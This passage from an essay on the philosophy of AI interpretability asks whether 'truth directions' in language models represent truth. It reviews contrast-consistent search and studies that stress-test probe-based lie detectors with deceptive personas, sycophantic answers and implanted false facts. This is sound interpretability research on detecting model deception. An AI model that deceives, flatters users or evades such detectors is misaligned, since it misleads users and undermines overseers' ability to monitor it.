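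A defender can answer that the data will become more varied as engineers add satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. The sceptic can reply that these too come from instruments that people designed, at scales they chose. Physicists also use different theories at different scales, which do not always reduce smoothly to one another, so even data from every scale might not lead to one set of concepts.

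A better answer for the defender is that people photograph dogs partly because dogs exist and resemble one another, so data made by people reflects the structure of the world. Both explanations can then be true. But if networks get *dog* from us, the fact that they have it adds little to the evidence that *dog* marks a real similarity.

To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to vary the data, the learner and the world one at a time. The table compares the groupings each explanation predicts with those of an ordinary network trained on ordinary data.

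| Change | Structure in the world | Human-made data | Shared design and objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors left running unattended replace photographs that people chose | same | different | same |
| A learner with a very different design and objective uses the ordinary data | same | same | different |
| An ordinary network learns from a simulated world where unfamiliar features go together | follow the simulated world | no prediction | largely unchanged |

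The sensors should include some unlike human senses, such as radar, since a camera left in a field still records the light that people see. All the networks must be tested on the same inputs, which is awkward when one has learned from radar. The set of inputs must be large, and the test must include the correction for chance, or it will detect only broad categories. The comparisons between vision and language models described above cover a wide range of learners, but they all use data that people collected.

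### Naturalness in the world and in the mind

Lewis thought naturalness belongs to properties themselves, and he rejected the idea that human psychology could make one property more natural than another. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors defends an account much closer to the one Lewis rejected. He represents concepts as regions in a space where similar things lie close together. The space for colours, for example, has the dimensions hue, saturation and brightness. On his account, a natural concept has to occupy a convex region, meaning that everything between two of its members is also a member. Green occupies a convex region. *Grue* doesn't if we add a dimension for the date of examination, because it consists of a green part before the cutoff date and a separate blue part after it.

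Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, argue that Gärdenfors's criterion solves only one of two problems. It solves the problem of abundance by picking out a small set from the far too many properties there are, and it helps to predict how people think. The other problem, objectivity, is to ensure that the chosen properties mark real divisions in the world, and no criterion based only on the mind can do that. *Orc* probably meets Gärdenfors's criterion as well as *tiger* does, although there are no orcs. They conclude that Gärdenfors has described cognitive sparseness and should not call it naturalness.

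His criterion rules out even less when applied to a network. A linear probe classifies every point on one side of a flat boundary as "dog", and any such region is convex. If foxes seen at dusk fall on the dog side, *dog, or fox seen at dusk* also occupies a convex region of the network's space.

The evidence of convergence supports something like cognitive sparseness for networks and people together. Networks that learn from human data favour a small set of the vast number of ways of sorting pictures, and at a coarse level this set overlaps with ours. Whatever the cause of the overlap, an interpreter can use it to predict a network's behaviour. Convergence is weaker evidence for naturalness in Lewis's sense, because it can arise without a corresponding division in nature. For example, language models trained on the same fantasy novels should form similar concepts of orcs.

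Scholz and Vosgerau suggest that a reliable connection to the world is missing. They think it can come from learning from the results of one's own actions, and above all from scientific measurement, which people design to reduce their own influence on the results. By that standard, agreement between networks would count for more if they had learned by acting on the world, or from instruments unlike our senses, than from captions.

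### Concepts that have no human name

Suppose researchers find that a network's "dog" state responds to a faint texture that has no name and appears in almost every photograph of a dog but in few others. By calling the state "dog", they could predict its behaviour well until someone added the texture to a picture of a teapot. Calling it noise would be worse, because the texture does predict dogs.

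The interpreter should name the texture T and define it by a measurement that others can repeat. They can then test how far T extends by looking for it in photographs from other cameras, in networks trained by other methods, and on real dogs. If T comes from the way dogs' hairs lie, the network has detected a property of dogs that zoologists could study, and people could learn the concept. If T comes from the software that compressed the photographs, it is an artefact and will disappear when the software changes. The interpreter should report T in either case, because T opens the gate.

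Naming T leaves open whether the state represents T or represents dogs by means of T. A person may recognise a friend by her walk without having any thoughts about walks. On Williams's account of perception, what a state represents depends on its function. The training labels are then a reason to choose *dog*, which would make the state's response to the teapot with the added texture a mistake. If later layers also use the state for other purposes, such as judging which camera took the picture, T becomes the better candidate. Until someone has checked for such uses, the interpreter can record that T triggers the state and that engineers trained the network to detect dogs, without deciding what the state represents.

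## Does a "truth" direction in a language model represent truth?

Researchers have found directions in language models along which activation is high for true statements and low for false ones. Many call these truth directions and hope to use them to detect when a model states something it has the information to reject. Chalmers hopes for "thought logging", a running record of an AI system's beliefs and other attitudes, which would require interpreting its internal states in a similar way. Most of the other concepts that these directions might represent are everyday ones, unlike *grue* or an unnamed texture. The case therefore tests whether constraints on content can choose between ordinary candidates as well as exclude bizarre ones.

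### Five candidate contents

On a list of statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia", at least five interpretations of a truth direction fit equally well. One is *true*, and the table lists four others, each with a case where it differs from *true*.

| Rival content | Where it differs from *true* |
|---|---|
| *widely believed* | Common misconceptions, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia |
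| *likely to appear in text* | A wrong answer that follows a run of other wrong answers |
| *what the prompted speaker would say* | "The Earth is flat", when the prompt casts the model as a flat-earther |
| *true if about cities, otherwise widely believed* | Misconceptions about anything except cities |

The last one is gerrymandered.

### Searching for truth without labels

A researcher who trains a probe on labelled statements teaches it what people think is true, and people may have no reliable labels for the questions that matter most. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction without using any labels. They relied on logic instead, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true and one of them must be. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

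1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No", and record the model's activations for both.
2. Subtract the average activations of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the last word.
3. Use a linear probe to turn the activations for each text into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true. Call the two numbers *p*⁺ and *p*⁻.
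4. Adjust the probe to make this quantity as small as possible, on average over all the questions: [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term penalises hedging. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

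Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly. Choosing the answer to which the model gave the higher probability, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also tested the models with wrongly answered questions placed before each real question. Most of the models were unaffected, but one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the method's accuracy on that model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This is some evidence against interpreting the direction as *likely to appear in text*, though it comes from a single model.

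The objective does not determine which end of the direction is the true one, because a probe with all its answers reversed has the same loss if *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ add up to 1. Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy, and suggested that statements containing "and" could in principle be used to identify the true end.

### Other features that pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the objective hardly constrains what a probe detects. A probe can minimize the loss by detecting any feature that sorts questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. It could give *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for even questions, and *p*⁺ = 0 and *p*⁻ = 1 for odd ones. Each pair adds up to 1 and contains a 0, so the loss is zero, which is the lowest a probe that detected truth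 could reach.

A second theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. Given any probe and any way of sorting the questions, we can build a new probe by replacing *p*⁺ with 1 − *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁻ for each question the original sorts differently. The new probe sorts the questions in the chosen way. On a slightly corrected version of the objective, it has exactly the same loss as the original, because the two changes cancel out, as in a permuted interpretation.

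The theorems show that such probes exist, but a linear probe might not be able to express them, and training might not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. In one, the model processed film reviews and the probe was meant to detect whether each was positive. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 per cent, and many probes identified the added word perfectly instead. When they added a sentence giving a character's opinion, the probes detected that opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

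In a subtler experiment, the texts were descriptions to sort by topic. The prompt said that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer about companies, but it did not include her answer to the question at hand. Almost half of the probes gave the answer she would have given about companies and did well on other topics. Their outputs fit an ordinary concept, *what Alice would say*. Someone who saw only the outputs might instead describe what the probes detect as *correct, unless the text is about a company*, which looks gerrymandered.

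The distractions had less effect on a model trained to follow instructions, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before it affected the probes. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the probes in the second experiment may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer. They still expected the problem to persist with other methods, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs is roughly consistent.

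### How far do truth directions generalise?

Much of the later work uses labels, which rule out "Banana" and "Shed". But a probe trained on labels may pick up our labelling choices rather than what the model knows, as *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects. The wording of the statements, at least, explains little of a probe's accuracy. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier that sees only the wording does little better than chance on most of the standard sets of true and false statements.

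Researchers usually report a score called AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on every layer of a 32-layer Llama model, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probes were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 they scored close to 0 on statements containing "not", so they ranked "Paris is not in France" above "Paris is not in Australia". This fault disappeared in the middle layers. The early direction could represent *true if the sentence lacks "not", false if it contains it*, but a more natural content, *names a city with its own country*, fits the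 same results. The preference for natural contents suggests a test, because a false sentence such as "Paris is larger than France" should activate the early direction if the second description is right.

How well a probe generalizes also depends on the difficulty of the statements. In layer 25, a probe trained on statements that count how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the layer contained information that the first probe failed to detect.

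*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks mostly point in very different directions, and concluded that there is no universal geometry of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues disagree in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, ethics and fiction. Each probe transferred well to the other kinds, but scored only about 0.55 on answers that a model had changed to please a user and on statements from a model told to pretend to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all the data did well on everything. A general direction may therefore exist even when probes transfer poorly, since each probe may have learned a mixture of general and specialised signals.

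The results on fiction count against interpreting the direction as representing literal truth, because the fictional truths included sentences such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true only in the story. *Correct in the relevant setting* seems to fit better, although the content then depends on a setting that someone has to specify.

### Personas and other confounders

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) test the rival contents most directly, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three language models play 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal citizen of Orwell's *1984*. They scored probes from earlier work by how well the probes ranked true answers above the characters' false ones. The table gives AUROC scores for three of these probes and a new one, on Llama 3.3 70B.

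| Training data for the probe | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against likelihood | Truth against a character's belief | Truth against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts, stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Stories about honest and deceptive characters | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
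| Plain facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the first column of scores, the true answers follow an ordinary prompt and the false ones follow a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, both kinds of answer follow the persona prompt. Each of the last three columns separates truth from one alternative. For likelihood, the prompt contains a series of wrong answers, which makes another wrong answer more likely. For belief, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13. For instructions, only the wrong answer follows a formatting rule. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answer supplied is either "(13)" or "[11]".

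On the last test, every earlier probe except one fell below 0.5, and the exception ranked answers backwards on other tests. Many supposed truth directions apparently tracked something closer to *what the instructions call for*. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) attributes this to training data in which the true answer is always the prescribed answer. A probe trained on such data cannot separate the two, so researchers should train probes on honest and deceptive contexts together.

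The new probe's perfect scores in the last three columns are unsurprising, since its training data was deliberately built to break these links. Its score of 0.976 with the persona prompt is better evidence, because its training data included no personas. The list of rival explanations is probably still incomplete, since on another model the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three confounder tests but scored 0.171 with the same persona prompt.

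Several interpretations still fit even the new probe. The researchers kept only questions that the default assistant answers correctly, so *true* and *what the default assistant accepts* never differ in their data. Most people today also reject the beliefs of the flat-earther and the medieval physician, so *widely believed* fits these cases too.

Other experiments separate *true* from what the model accepts. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers implanted false facts in a model, and truth probes then classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe at the first turn of a conversation and applied it unchanged to later turns. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output followed whichever answer the model kept as the conversation continued. The direction may represent truth, in which case the model was mistaken about the implanted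 facts, or it may represent *what this model accepts*, in which case the classification was correct. The second reading makes error impossible, which counts in favour of *true*. Someone who only wants to detect lies can use the direction whichever reading is correct.

Separating *true* from *widely believed* is harder. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes far outperform measures based on a model's outputs on questions designed around common misconceptions. So the activations contain information that distinguishes facts from popular mistakes, but a probe trained on uncontroversial facts may not detect it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found a direction, almost at right angles to the truth direction, that separates what people of a past era believed from what they rejected. This is good evidence that one model represents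 truth and belief separately, at least for past eras.

### Applying the constraints

Lewis's constraint excludes the mixture of truth and popular belief, because the mixture's definition contains the definitions of both parts and of cities. The constraint may not favour *true* over the remaining candidates, though. Defining *likely to appear in text* involves strings of letters and how often they occur. Defining truth for a sentence also involves what the sentence means, which on Lewis's theory depends on the conventions, beliefs and desires of a whole population, so *likely to appear in text* could have the shorter definition. If the direction applies to claims instead of sentences, *true* has the shorter definition, because Lewis treats a claim as a class of possible worlds, and the claim is true if the actual world belongs to that class. An interpreter would therefore have to settle what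 the direction applies to before comparing the lengths of the definitions.

Williams's constraint, substantive rationality, also excludes the mixture, since nothing about cities gives a thinker reason to treat them differently. The constraint can also help us choose between *true* and *widely believed* if we know what the model is trying to do. Suppose a state leads a model to recommend an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. The recommendation is reasonable if the state means that umbrellas keep people dry, and less directly reasonable if it means that people think they do. The constraint therefore favors *true* for a model that gives advice. But for a system whose aim is to continue text, the most reasonable thing to write is whatever is likely, or whatever the speaker would say. A chat model has been trained both to continue text and to give advice, and the constraint does not determine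 which aim we should attribute to it.

Requiring a simple encoding is the weakest constraint on what a "truth" direction represents. It rules out contents that only a complex probe could recover, probably including whether a question has an even number of letters. But truth, Alice's opinion and the beliefs of a past era all seem to have simple encodings, so the constraint doesn't distinguish between them. It can even favour the wrong candidate, as when the word "Banana" was easier to find than the sentiment of a review.

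The interpretation that natural latents favour depends on which observations we compare. Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss truth directions, so this is an informal application of their definitions. Suppose the two observations are documents by unconnected writers. Both reveal what people generally take the capital of Australia to be, so the shared variable is close to *widely believed*. The two halves of a single document also share a speaker, which favours *what the prompted speaker would say*. The shared variable is the fact itself only if one of the observations comes from outside the text, such as a visit to the parliament in Canberra, and a language model trained on text has no such observation. None of these comparisons gives a reason to choose the mixture, although some gerrymandered combinations of shared variables would still pass, as *dog, or male fox* did.

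The constraints therefore give fairly good reason to exclude the mixture, but little reason to prefer one ordinary content over another. They favor *true* only if the interpreter also makes an assumption about the model's aims, what the direction applies to, or which observations count.

### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, take a more practical approach. They propose four standards, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree, for deciding whether a state in a language model is enough like a belief to be called one.

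- Accuracy: the state is mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: its verdicts fit together across "not", "and" and changes of wording.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works on every subject.
- Use: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in deciding what to write.

Accuracy is a version of the principle of charity, and it separates the candidate interpretations only if the test includes cases where they differ. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier shown that another team's probes scored over 80 per cent on common facts but only 40 to 60 per cent once the test included negated statements. Some rival interpretations can never be separated by a test, because researchers need questions with known answers, and on those questions *true* coincides with *accepted by scientists* or *true and easy to check online*.

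Coherence excludes *likely to appear in text*, because two sentences with the same meaning can differ greatly in how often people write them. It excludes few of the other ordinary candidates. A flat-earther's beliefs can be coherent, and so is *true in such-and-such a possible world*, for any world. Herrmann and Levinstein also count *believed by most Westerners* as coherent. Majority opinion can violate strict coherence, however. If one person accepts both A and B, a second accepts only A, and a third accepts only B, then two of the three accept A and two accept B, but only one accepts "A and B". Such violations may be too rare to show up in a test that requires only approximate coherence.

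Uniformity counts against the mixture if the model encodes facts about cities in one direction and all other facts in another. But if a single direction encodes the mixture, an interpreter can call that direction perfectly uniform.

How the model uses a state is the standard most likely to distinguish between the ordinary candidates for what that state represents. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest pushing the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and checking whether the model starts recommending a newspaper instead. If the state meant *widely believed*, changing it should mainly affect answers about what people think. If it meant *what the prompted speaker would say*, changing it should directly alter the speaker's statements. A belief should affect those statements less directly, since a liar also needs accurate beliefs in order to mislead. Herrmann and Levinstein admit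 that nobody yet has a comprehensive test, because we don't know the overall method a language model uses to decide what to write.

Ying and colleagues partly tested whether a model uses its truth directions. They took 1,024 factual questions, paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, and pushed a Llama model's activations along different truth directions. Most of the directions specific to one subject made the model favour the correct answer slightly more, and on average they raised its odds against the wrong answer by about 5 per cent. The general direction, which distinguished true from false on every subject, lowered those odds by about 7 per cent. The effects are small, and a test of factual knowledge favours the specialised directions. They suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specialised ones, so that a probe can read it but the model does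 not use it. If so, the general direction best meets the standard of uniformity but fails the standard of use, because the model uses directions that are each specific to one subject. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track truth in this piecemeal way, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single state that represents truth.
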